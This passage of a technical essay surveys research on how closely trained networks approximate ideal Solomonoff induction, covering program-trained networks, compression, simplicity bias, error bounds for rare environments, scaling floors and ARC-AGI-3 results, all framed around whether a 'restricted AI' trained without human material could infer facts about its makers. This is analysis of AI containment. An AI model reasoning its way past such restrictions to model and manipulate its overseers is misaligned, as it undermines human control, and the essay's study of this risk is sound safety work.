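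They then trained five kinds of network, which were transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with a stack to store symbols, and recurrent networks with a tape to store them. Each kind came in three sizes, and each training run used 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. The random programs were written in BrainPhoque, a universal language with seven instructions, and ran for at most 1,000 steps. For comparison, they also trained networks on two other kinds of data.

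| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random context trees | Context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian predictor | The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | An upper limit on Solomonoff's log loss | All the networks did better than the limit |

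Larger networks generally had lower regret on all three kinds of data. However, the result for random programs is weaker than it looks, because nobody can compute Solomonoff's exact loss and Grau-Moya and colleagues had to use an upper limit instead. They took the program behind each output, removed useless instructions, and calculated the loss of a predictor that gave the output only this program's weight. Solomonoff's mixture also adds the weight of every other program that prints the same output, so its loss can be much lower. If 1,024 programs of 30 bits each print a certain output, the limit is 30 bits, but the mixture's loss is at most 20. A network with a loss of 25 bits would beat the limit and still be at least 5 bits behind the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the limit loose and say they cannot guarantee that their networks imitate Solomonoff induction's universality.

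They also tested whether learning from random programs helped with the other kinds of data. The transformers became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, and the LSTMs improved most on the context trees. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed badly even on context trees, where they had matched the exact predictor at the original length. The LSTMs got worse more gradually. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length, so matching it on 256 symbols did not mean that the transformers had learned the same general method.

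A network's architecture also limits which programs it can imitate. A transformer passes each symbol through a fixed number of layers, so following a 1,000-step program directly could take about 1,000 layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that shortcuts exist for some computations. For example, a transformer can reproduce $T$ steps of a machine with a small fixed memory using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. A network can also work in stages by writing out intermediate results. Without a shortcut or extra stages, the network may be unable to predict the output of even a very short program.

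*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that a learner in these experiments does not know in advance which universal machine produced its data. An ideal learner would have to assign a probability to every possible machine, which is as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction.

### Letting the network choose its programs

Most random programs print something trivial. Grau-Moya and colleagues made interesting ones 137 times as common by drawing instructions from a simple statistical model instead of giving each instruction equal probability. They prove that the mixture remains universal under mild conditions, because changing the sampling in this way is equivalent to changing the reference machine. Developers can therefore favour almost any kind of program without excluding the others, but they still have to choose which kind to favour.

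Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained one network to make that choice for another. Both start with random weights. The *generator* writes programs for a small universal machine, and the *learner* learns to predict their output. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but adding random bytes can make output arbitrarily hard to predict. They instead rewarded programs that would change the learner's weights in a direction similar to its recent progress. This reward is close to zero for programs the learner has already mastered and for pure noise.

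They then tested the learner on data that neither network had trained on, including English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its loss on these data fell steadily as the two networks trained for longer and grew larger. The learner also learned new tasks from examples. When shown pairs of numbers with their sums, it at first copied numbers it had seen. After about four examples it began to get the last four binary digits right, and after eight examples the first four as well. It reached nearly 100% accuracy at reversing strings.

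A comparison network trained on random programs, weighted towards short ones as in Solomonoff's prior, improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples. Cowsik and colleagues searched 164 million such programs and found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci or geometric ones. The generator had found both within 512 rounds, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 on average. Programs drawn from the universal prior can therefore be poor training data for a reasoner with limited computation, even if the prior is ideal for one with unlimited computation.

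Cowsik and colleagues distinguish *universal structure*, such as copying and repetition, from *contingent information*, the facts about a particular world. More computation can produce universal structure, but contingent information has to come from contact with that world, which limits what a restricted AI can learn from programs. Their learner improved at predicting English without seeing any, but that gives no reason to think it learned that English speakers have spouses or dislike being interrupted. Networks trained on artificial grammars, which people had designed with language in mind, did better on text and code but worse on images and sound.

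The experiments were small, with networks of fewer than 25 million weights. The researchers chose the training settings partly by checking the loss on real text and DNA, so those settings reflected a little information about natural data.

### Text models that compress images

The best-known evidence about large language models comes from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues. *Arithmetic coding* turns any predictor into a compressor whose files are about as long as the predictor's total log loss, so better predictions produce smaller files.

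Genewein and colleagues recount that the team used Chinchilla, a text-trained model with 70 billion weights, to compress images and recorded speech. Chinchilla reduced images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. It found patterns within each file as it went along, much as it would when learning from examples in a text.

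The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data seems to depend on a model's size or the breadth of its training. Text-trained transformers with at most 3.2 million weights made images larger when used to compress them. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small networks are good at compressing the kinds of data they trained on, but that transfer to other kinds is generally weak.

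These figures are an awkward test of Solomonoff induction because the length of a description should include the length of the program that decodes it. If the compressed file has to include Chinchilla's weights, it is about 140 times the size of the original gigabyte of data.

For the data a network trained on, there is a way round this. The sender can transmit the short training program in place of the finished weights, and the receiver can train an identical network while decoding the data piece by piece. The total length is then the network's accumulated loss during training plus the length of the training program. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the resulting inequality for data $D$ and a learning algorithm $T$:

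$$K(D)\;\le\;L_{\text{preq}}(D;T)+K(T)$$

$L_{\text{preq}}$ is the sum of the network's losses on each piece of data, measured before the network trains on that piece. A network that learns quickly therefore provides a fairly short description of its training data, even if it has billions of weights. But the inequality gives only an upper limit on $K(D)$, so a much shorter program might produce the same data by a mechanism that the network did not learn.

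### A preference for simple functions

A finite training set does not determine what a network should predict next, so the network's success on new data depends partly on what it tends to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their example of functions on the numbers 0 to 18 to evolution. If a very large population of creatures started with every such function in equal proportions, and only those with the right answer survived each day's test, the survivors after three days would still do no better than chance on a new number. Selection helps on new numbers only if the original population contained more of the functions that simple machinery can compute.

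A network's random starting weights play a similar role to the original population. There are 128 strings of seven bits, and therefore $2^{128}$ rules that answer yes or no to each string. If random weights produced every rule equally often, "always say no" would turn up about once in $10^{38}$ tries. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several studies, including *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, that found an implicit bias towards simple functions in untrained networks. Such a bias could explain why networks able to memorize their training data often learn a general rule instead.

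Training may strengthen the preference for simplicity. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* describes an experiment on small networks whose weights take only two values, so the researchers could estimate the length of the shortest program that prints them. This estimate often followed the training loss more closely than the weights' entropy did. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, which left no rule to find. They restrict their conclusion to small networks of this kind.

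How much this supports the similar-bias claim depends on how simplicity is measured. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) objects to using ordinary compression programs as the measure, because they mostly detect repeated pieces. A short program can generate the first million binary digits of π, but an ordinary compressor can barely shrink them. A network biased toward data that a compressor can shrink may therefore only be biased toward repetition.

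The evidence suggests that trained neural networks prefer simple hypotheses in a loose sense, but not that they give each hypothesis a weight close to $2^{-K}$ for any particular reference machine. This difference matters for conclusions about people drawn from sparse data, because a theory with a short program may still be hard for a transformer to represent or learn.

### Does fitting data find mechanisms?

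Zenil and colleagues argue mainly against the claim that training on log loss amounts to Solomonoff induction. A predictor minimizes log loss by matching the training distribution, whatever it is, and the loss formula doesn't list programs or weight them by $2^{-\ell}$. If a network trained on random programs behaves like Solomonoff's mixture, it does so because of how those programs were chosen. More computation brings the network closer to the training distribution but doesn't change that distribution.

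This refutes the claim that any network trained to predict text will approach Solomonoff's probabilities because of its loss function. It does not refute the weaker claim of Grau-Moya and colleagues, because it follows from the same equation as the meta-learning derivation. Zenil and colleagues also accept that a network could learn to search for programs, but they argue that a low loss is not enough to show that it has.

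A test of the difference used 11,250 small programs that print bits by fixed rules, such as repeating a pattern or combining earlier bits. For each of 48 target programs, a predictor saw the first 16 bits and had to continue the sequence for another 64. Some predictors had the list of programs and could average over those that matched the first 16 bits.

| Predictor | Correct bits out of the next 64 | Sequences continued exactly |
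|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54% | 0 of 48 |
| Context tree weighting | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| Listed programs, shorter ones weighted more | 65% | 5 of 48 |
| Listed programs, equal weights | 75% | 8 of 48 |

Random guessing would get about 50% of the bits right. Context tree weighting predicted the next bit with far lower log loss than the transformer, but it did no better at continuing the sequences. A predictor can therefore improve on log loss, the usual measure, without getting closer to the mechanism behind the data.

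However, the comparison is a lopsided test of trained networks. The transformer had two layers and trained for 450 steps on the same 16 bits it had to continue, with no earlier training on similar sequences. The program-based predictors started with a list that contained the right answer. Zenil and colleagues say that the transformer does not represent a frontier language model. It does not represent Grau-Moya's networks either, which were trained on millions of sequences from other programs. The results also give little support to Solomonoff's prior. Having a list of candidate mechanisms helped the program-based predictors, but weighting the candidates equally worked better on average than weighting them by program length.

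More recently, Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of real language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They showed each model sequences made up of three different digits and compared its predictions with those of a very simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. By domination, a Bayesian mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight can't fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits behind it. On the worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

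The limit of 3.32 bits assumes a weight of one tenth for the simple code, but nobody had built that weight into the models. A perfectly Bayesian mixture that gave the code a weight of one in 10,000 could fall 13.3 bits behind it. When the researchers extended the sequences to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit stayed within about 7 to 13 bits of the code, which is consistent with such a mixture. Three others kept falling further behind, which is harder to reconcile with any fixed weight.

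The method also affected the results. The researchers counted only the probability a model gave to the three digits, which for one model discarded up to 83% of its probability. Putting a space after each digit considerably changed some of their other measurements. A language model also learns its prior from documents, where a string of digits is more likely to be a phone number or a table entry than the output of a tiny program. Predicting the output of tiny programs badly is therefore evidence against a universal prior, but not against Bayesian updating on the kind of text the model trained on.

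Genewein and colleagues report more direct evidence of departures from Bayesian updating, found by Fabian Falck and colleagues in tests of large language models. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 60% now should expect, on average, to give it 60% after seeing more flips. Any change the Bayesian expected should already be in the forecast. Falck and colleagues found that the models systematically violated this property. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory implies Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is true, but it means nobody can infer a real model's behaviour from the theory alone. Sterkenburg's complaint that almost any computable method can count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction still applies to large models, for which no one can calculate the exact mixture.

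### How far a network's conclusions reach

Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict how Stockfish, a powerful chess program, evaluated 530 million positions from 10 million games. The networks learned from these evaluations to play strong chess without searching ahead, and one with 136 million weights solved 94.5% of a set of puzzles that it had not seen in training. Still, even a network with 270 million weights did not equal Stockfish.

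Stockfish had already done the search, and training stored an approximation of its results in the weights. An ideal inducer would not need Stockfish, since it could work out the value of every position from the rules. A network trained on physics papers has no equivalent of Stockfish for human psychology. Nobody has simulated the evolution of species that write physics papers and trained the network on the results. It can amortize only the inferences that help it predict its training data, such as guessing how an author will continue an argument.

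Outside its training distribution, a network has no Bayesian guarantee. Genewein and colleagues say that its predictions may then differ arbitrarily from those of the exact mixture. They add that researchers cannot yet tell whether large models succeed on new tasks because their training covered something similar or because their architecture generalizes well. A restricted AI's first conversation with a person would be very unlike its corpus. An ideal inducer given the same corpus would already have weighed hypotheses about the person, while the network would rely on what it had learned for another purpose.

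Trained networks can also differ from the ideal when they act. A network that learns from records of other people's actions treats each action as evidence about what the person knew. If people in the records flatter those they know to be vain, a network that flatters someone may infer from its own remark that the listener is vain. Genewein and colleagues call such errors *causal delusions*. AIXI avoids them because it treats its actions as inputs it has chosen. A network would need to learn to separate its own choices from evidence, for example by acting during training and seeing the results.

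Some AI systems now do more than predict in a single pass. Zenil and colleagues point out that frontier developers combine language models with methods that build and test explicit programs. They consider these systems better candidates for inductive reasoning, though still limited. A restricted AI of this kind could consider theories of its makers that its training never rewarded, but it would have to search for them, using what the network had learned to decide which to try.

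## Does the gap to the ideal narrow with scale?

One can measure how far a trained network is from an ideal inducer by comparing their average loss over the training sources, their loss in a single rare environment, or the amount of data each needs to reach a given loss. Larger networks and more computation have clearly narrowed the gap in average loss. Progress in reducing the amount of data needed is modest for learning from a fixed text, but was very fast in 2026 for learning the rules of small games. The case for expecting progress is weakest for rare environments, which for a restricted AI include conversations with people.

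### How a small average error can hide a large one

Training pushes a network towards the Bayesian mixture of its training sources. The approximation gap $\eta$ is how much higher the network's expected log loss remains than the mixture's. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng work out what a given $\eta$ implies for the network's errors.

Let $\rho$ be the network's predictions and $\xi$ the exact mixture. Let $S(\mu,\rho)$ be the network's total expected squared error in environment $\mu$, the quantity that Solomonoff's error bound limits. If we draw environments with the same weights $w$ as in training, the network's average error is only slightly larger than the mixture's:

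$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\big[S(\mu,\rho)-S(\mu,\xi)\big]\;\le\;\ln 2\cdot\eta$$

If $\eta$ is 0.01 bit over a whole sequence, the average excess is at most 0.007. For comparison, assigning probability 1/2 to a bit that was certain adds 0.5. Networks have come about this close to the exact predictor, at least for the coin whose bias changed without warning.

Because the mixture's prediction is an average of the hypotheses' predictions, the network's average squared error is exactly the mixture's average squared error plus the squared distance between the network's prediction and the mixture's.

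The guarantee for any single environment is much weaker. With universal weights, the network's total error is at most of the order

$$K(\mu)+\eta\cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$$

The first term is the ideal inducer's limit, and the second comes from approximating the ideal inducer. Li and Teng prove that the second term cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because for infinitely many environments some predictor within $\eta$ of the mixture does this badly. The table shows how quickly the second term grows when $\eta$ is 0.01 bit.

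| Complexity of the environment | Limit on the exact mixture's error | Worst-case excess of the network, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 10 |
| 20 bits | 14 | 10,000 |
| 30 bits | 21 | 10 million |

The proof constructs a predictor that fails in one place:

1. Take an environment that always prints the same sequence, and find an opening stretch of that sequence to which the mixture gives a very small probability, $q$.
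2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except after this opening. There, for the next $N$ bits of the sequence, give 0 and 1 equal probability.
3. In training, the opening turns up with probability $q$, and each spoiled prediction then adds at most 1 bit of expected log loss. The total addition to $\eta$ is therefore at most $qN$.
4. In the chosen environment the opening always turns up, and each of the $N$ spoiled predictions adds a squared error of 1/2.

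If $q$ is $2^{-10}$, a budget of 0.01 bit allows ten spoiled predictions. If $q$ is $2^{-30}$, the same budget allows about 10.7 million, with a total squared error of about 5.4 million. Similarly, a network trained on physics papers could predict physics almost perfectly but guess at random whenever a text began with a greeting, and this would barely raise its training loss.

Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, and that they checked and revised every proof. The construction above is simple enough to check by hand.

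However, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that trained networks can't predict well in rare environments. The predictor in the construction fails because its designers concentrated all of its allowed error in one place, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks like it. A real network might handle a rare environment well because it resembles common ones. The theorem shows only that a low average loss does not guarantee this.

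### People as a rare environment

Another theorem by Li and Teng works for any training weights, not just universal ones. Suppose someone tests the network on a different mix of environments, in which none is more than $C$ times as common as it was in training. Compared with the exact mixture for the new mix, the network's average excess error is at most

$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\,\eta}\Big)^2$$

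If the test contains only one family of environments, such as conversations with people, $C$ is 1 divided by that family's share of the training data. The table again uses an $\eta$ of 0.01 bit.

| Share of training data | Limit on average excess error |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.007 |
| One part in 10 | 3.2 |
| One part in 1,000 | 28 |
| One part in 1,000,000 | about 7,600 |

The squared error on a binary sequence of 3,000 bits cannot exceed 6,000. The theorem therefore does not rule out any possible error on a sequence of that length if its family makes up a millionth of the training data.

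Scale can reduce only part of this limit. With $\eta$ at zero, the last row would still be about 14, because even the exact mixture starts with little weight on the rare family and shifts only after some evidence. The rest depends on $C\eta$, so for a family a thousand times rarer, $\eta$ must be a thousand times smaller to keep this term the same.

Li and Teng suggest that developers who want to protect a rare but important kind of task give it a larger share of the training data. The limit then depends on the new share rather than the old one. Raising the share from one part in a million to one part in a hundred would reduce the limit from about 7,600 to about 9. Developers of a restricted AI instead reduce the share of material about humans as far as they can. If they remove all of it, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

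This applies to conversations, motives and persuasion, which filtering can make rare, but not to the writing habits of the papers' authors.

The remedy also shows how easily later training could undo the restriction. If developers fine-tune the network on a mix in which a tenth of the sequences are conversations and the rest come from the old corpus, and the network again gets within a small $\eta$ of the mix, the theorem limits its errors on both. The old material preserves the network's accuracy on physics, and the conversations are no longer rare.

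Changing the training objective might also help with rare environments. If developers label the training sequences by category, they can minimize the excess loss on the worst category instead of the average, and the trained network doesn't need the labels. Without labels, they can train on the square of each sequence's log loss, which penalizes very bad predictions more heavily. For this objective, Li and Teng prove a limit that shrinks the term $\eta/w$ to its square root but adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Here $\eta$ is the excess in the squared loss, so the numbers are not directly comparable. A restricted AI trained either way might cope better with unfamiliar material than one trained on ordinary log loss.

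Training on random programs from a universal machine gives every environment some weight but doesn't remove the problem. If test environments follow the universal prior of a different machine, and the interpreters between the two machines take up to $c$ bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$. Interpreters of only 10 bits allow a $C$ of about a million.

The theory gives little information about how fast $\eta$ falls as training data grow. Li and Teng prove that the part of the error due to a finite sample shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but in their proof the rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For 20 flips of a fair coin, that square is about one in a trillion, so the bound becomes useful only after trillions of sequences. Real networks probably learn much faster, but researchers have to train them and measure to find out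 how much faster.

### Scaling laws and their floors

A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to the losses of networks of different sizes, which researchers use to predict the loss of larger ones. A common form is

$$L(N)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows. $E$ is the *floor*, the loss that the formula predicts for an infinitely large network.

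Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained networks with between 150 million and 1.4 billion weights on the same 200 million tokens of web text. A *token* is a word or part of a word. With $N$ in billions, their fit was

$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

The losses are measured per token using natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. By this formula, doubling the network from 300 to 600 million weights halves its distance from the floor, from about 0.17 to about 0.08.

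Kim and colleagues found lower floors than 3.43 by training in other ways on the same text, so 3.43 is not the loss of an ideal reasoner with that text.

| Method of training on the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard method, best size and settings | 3.75 (measured) |
| One ever larger network, with a strong penalty on large weights | 3.43 (floor) |
| Ever more networks of 300 million weights, predictions averaged | 3.34 (floor) |
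| The same, with settings chosen for large groups | 3.27 (floor) |
| Ever more and ever larger networks | 3.17 (floor) |

A fitted floor is the limit of scaling up one training method, and a better method can go below it. Each of these methods is a program, so an ideal inducer given the same text would have a total loss at most a fixed number of bits higher than that of any of them, however long the test. Averaged per token over a long test, the ideal's loss therefore cannot be noticeably above the lowest floor. It could be well below, but nobody can calculate how far.

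Kim and colleagues also fitted curves for growing amounts of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for three methods level off at similar losses, between 1.89 and 1.96. If all three methods would predict as well as possible with unlimited text, this shared limit would be the entropy of the text. An ideal inducer would approach the same limit, so the gap in average loss would disappear. These limits are extrapolated far beyond the four amounts of text used, and Kim and colleagues expect the fits to be noisy.

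These numbers still allow a rough estimate of how much computation can help when the data is fixed. If the entropy is about 1.9, the standard method is about 1.85 above it and the best method about 1.27 above it, so unlimited computation would remove about a third of the excess. Part of the remaining excess depends on facts that the 200 million tokens do not contain, which an ideal inducer could not recover either. A better method could still remove the rest.

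The gap in average loss narrows with scale on test data of the same kind as the training data. The size of the remaining gap is unknown, because the loss at which the measured curves level off depends on the method.

### More computation on the same text

Restricted developers have a fixed corpus and can't fill its gaps with more web text. Other developers are heading towards a similar limit. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for training grows fourfold a year. Both groups therefore have a practical interest in how much a network can learn from the same text with more computation.

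The simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text repeatedly. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), in earlier experiments up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, but the gains from further passes quickly diminished. Kim and colleagues found that with enough passes the loss on new text rises again because of *overfitting*, in which the network learns accidental details of its training text that don't carry over. Larger networks also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

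A strong enough penalty on large weights solved this. The best penalty for the larger networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the networks grew, up to the largest size. That network was 140 times larger than it would be under the standard rule for using computation efficiently with so little text.

Averaging several networks, each started from different random weights and trained on the text in a different order, helped further. Three networks of 300 million weights together did better than the best result predicted for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that separately trained networks pick up different features of the data. Averaging networks loosely resembles an ideal inducer's averaging over hypotheses, except that the networks all count equally, however well each has predicted the data.

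Kim and colleagues measured the benefit in *data efficiency*, which is the amount of text the standard method would need to do equally well, divided by the amount they used. Their best group of five large networks reached 3.75. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would reach 5.17, and the fits suggest this factor would stay about the same with more text.

Most of this benefit did not require a large final system. Eight networks with 300 million weights each generated text, and a single network of that size, trained on both this text and the original, kept 83% of the group's improvement. More surprisingly, a 300-million-weight network outperformed a teacher of the same size. After training on the real text and text the teacher had generated, it reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with the teacher's 3.57. The generated text contained no new facts about the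 world, so the improvement came from processing the same facts again.

The savings were larger in mathematics. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model with three billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A group of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% of a model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. The comparison slightly favors the new method, since the better settings might also have helped the second model. Both methods also started from a model already trained on a great deal of human text.

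*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers penalties and scaling laws, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) covers artificial documents.

A factor of five is useful to developers, but people who picture a superintelligence deducing human nature from a few remarks are imagining a much larger improvement. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn some regularity in how authors respond to criticism, it might now need about 200. This assumes that the factor applies to each regularity separately, which the experiments did not test. The improvement would do little to help the network learn a regularity with only three examples in the corpus.

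### Thinking in place of observing

All the methods above change how a network learns during training. A *reasoning model* also uses more computation each time it is given a problem, writing out intermediate steps such as hypotheses, calculations and checks before it answers. This lets it carry out more steps in sequence than its layers alone would allow.

Such reasoning can reduce the amount of data a system needs. Suppose a game follows one of 16 equally likely rules, and each move gets a yes or a no. A player who tests one rule at a time needs about 8.4 moves on average to find the right one. A player who first works out what every rule predicts for every possible move does far more thinking, but needs only 4 moves if the game allows moves that split the remaining rules in half each time.

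However much the player thinks, it needs at least four answers, because it needs four bits and each answer provides at most one. An ideal inducer that also chose its moves well would reach that limit in any such game. So for a system that interacts with the world, the gap in data needed is the number of observations it makes minus the smallest number that could have been enough.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

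ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, released this set of small turn-based games in March 2026. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

The benchmark is unusually relevant because of how it is scored. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, only actions that change the state of the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. On each level, the AI is compared with the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time. The human's number of actions is divided by the AI's, and the result is squared. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns nothing extra.

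When ARC-AGI-3 was released, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize revised its paper in April and put the best score at release at 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Two later models scored no higher. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives them 0.43% and 0.18%. In 160 records of their play and reasoning, ARC Prize found that the models often understood the immediate effect of an action but fitted it into a mistaken idea of how the game worked.

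Then the scores rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The 62.7% figure comes from the fairest basis for comparing companies, ARC Prize's Standard *harness* (the software that connects a model to the games). In this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Memory had also made a large difference for an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it could keep its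 reasoning and 7.8% when it lost it after each action.

ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which shows how thinking can replace observation.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Cost of the test, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
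| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and nearly halved the cost. The model used more computation on each action but needed so many fewer actions that its total computation fell. When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, the amount of reasoning effort made little difference.

ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This looks more like a search for a short program that explains the data than anything in the scaling experiments does, though it doesn't show that Astra weighs programs as Solomonoff induction does.

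In games like these, the best systems went from needing far more experience than people to needing less within six months. This is strong evidence that AI systems don't always have to learn slowly from new data. It doesn't show how close they are to the ideal, because the benchmark compares them with people, and nobody has calculated the minimum number of actions needed.

ARC Prize also points out that its games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One observation can rule out a hypothesis for good. People are less predictable. If someone approves a design on Monday and rejects a similar one on Tuesday, the cause may be flattery, fatigue or a real difference between the designs, and it could take many observations to tell which.

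### What the models already knew

All of these models trained on enormous amounts of human text before they played the games. People designed the games for people, so it helps to know what people find natural as a goal, an obstacle or a reward. A system that starts with this knowledge gives the right rules a higher prior weight and needs fewer observations to find them.

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of the best AI systems was still fundamentally limited by the range of knowledge they had acquired. ARC Prize regards Astra's later results as real progress towards generalization, so the conclusion may no longer hold in that form. But no result for a model trained on human text can establish how well a model trained without it would do.

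AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without human games, but it was given the rules, while ARC-AGI-3 hides its rules. A closer comparison would be a system that attempts such puzzles without training on human text. ARC Prize gave one of its 2025 paper awards to *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, by Liao and Gu, and its first prize to a paper on reasoning with very small networks. Both papers predate the interactive games. If systems of this kind learned the rules of new games as quickly as Astra, that would be much better evidence about a restricted AI than Astra's score.

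A restricted AI might still learn the general skill of forming and testing hypotheses, since that skill is very useful in mathematics and physics, but it would not know which hypotheses about people are likely. In the example of the 16 rules, it would be like a player who could plan perfect experiments but did not have the list of rules.

### Performance off the beaten track

The evidence about rare environments is more limited, and some of it fits the pattern Li and Teng describe, in which good average results hide poor ones. For example, The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 had a much smaller lead on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with two other models, and its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also far smaller.

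On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It could not have inferred them from the game, so it must have relied on what it already knew about puzzles. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data for puzzles like the first. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, but nobody outside the company knows which data it used, and one puzzle is weak evidence. The same uncertainty applies to Astra, which OpenAI released six months after the benchmark.

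Help from human designers can also hide the problem. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6, using a hand-designed harness, scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game the designers knew and 0% on one they did not. The strategy came from the designers and did not transfer to the unfamiliar game.

Li and Teng cite similar findings from *distillation*, in which a network learns to imitate a larger one. In earlier studies, the imitator improved on average but got worse on underrepresented groups. By their theorem, this can happen whenever training controls only the average, because those groups contribute little to it.

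So there is no general reason to expect the gap in rare environments to close as fast as the gap in average loss. It could still close, because a reasoning model doesn't have to rely only on its network's first prediction. It could treat its first conversation with a person as an unfamiliar game, write down several explanations of what the person said and look for remarks that would distinguish between them. The better results on ARC-AGI-3 came from this kind of work. Li and Teng's theorems apply to the model's final predictions but don't cover the process that produces them.

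None of these measurements used a network trained without human data. A direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same restricted corpus and, with no further training, compare how well they predict ordinary conversation. If the larger networks improved on conversation about as much as on physics papers, scale would be narrowing the gap in predicting people too. If they improved only on physics papers, their lower average loss would be almost no evidence of what they could infer about humans.

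## What reasoner should a restricted design assume?

Developers who want to train a restricted AI have to decide when a corpus is clean enough, and their answer depends on how good a reasoner they assume the AI will be. People base two arguments on the ideal inducer, one reassuring and one alarming, and usually give too little support for either.

### The ceiling argument

The reassuring argument goes like this:

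1. From the training data and everything else the system starts with, the ideal inducer could not infer a certain fact about people.
2. No system can infer more than the ideal inducer from the same data and starting information.
3. The system has no other information that bears on the fact.
4. Therefore the system cannot infer the fact.

The claim that no system can beat the ideal inducer has the best support, because Ebtekar and colleagues prove something close to it. However, a system can still guess a fact by luck, and the theorem holds only up to a constant number of bits that depends on the reference machine. If that constant were 100 bits, we could conclude nothing from the theorem about a 10-bit fact, so the argument requires a reference machine that keeps the constant small.

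In a restricted design, the claim more likely to be false is that the system has no other information. The system starts with its own code, which people wrote. To judge which parts of the code matter, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking what a reasoner with unlimited computation could have worked out in 1960. It could have derived any software that follows from mathematics and the data of the time, and they think that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer. It could not have derived later accidents of art, culture and politics, even small ones like the name of the programming language Python, which comes from a television comedy group. The claim also has to stay true for as long as the system runs, and a single email from a user can make it false.

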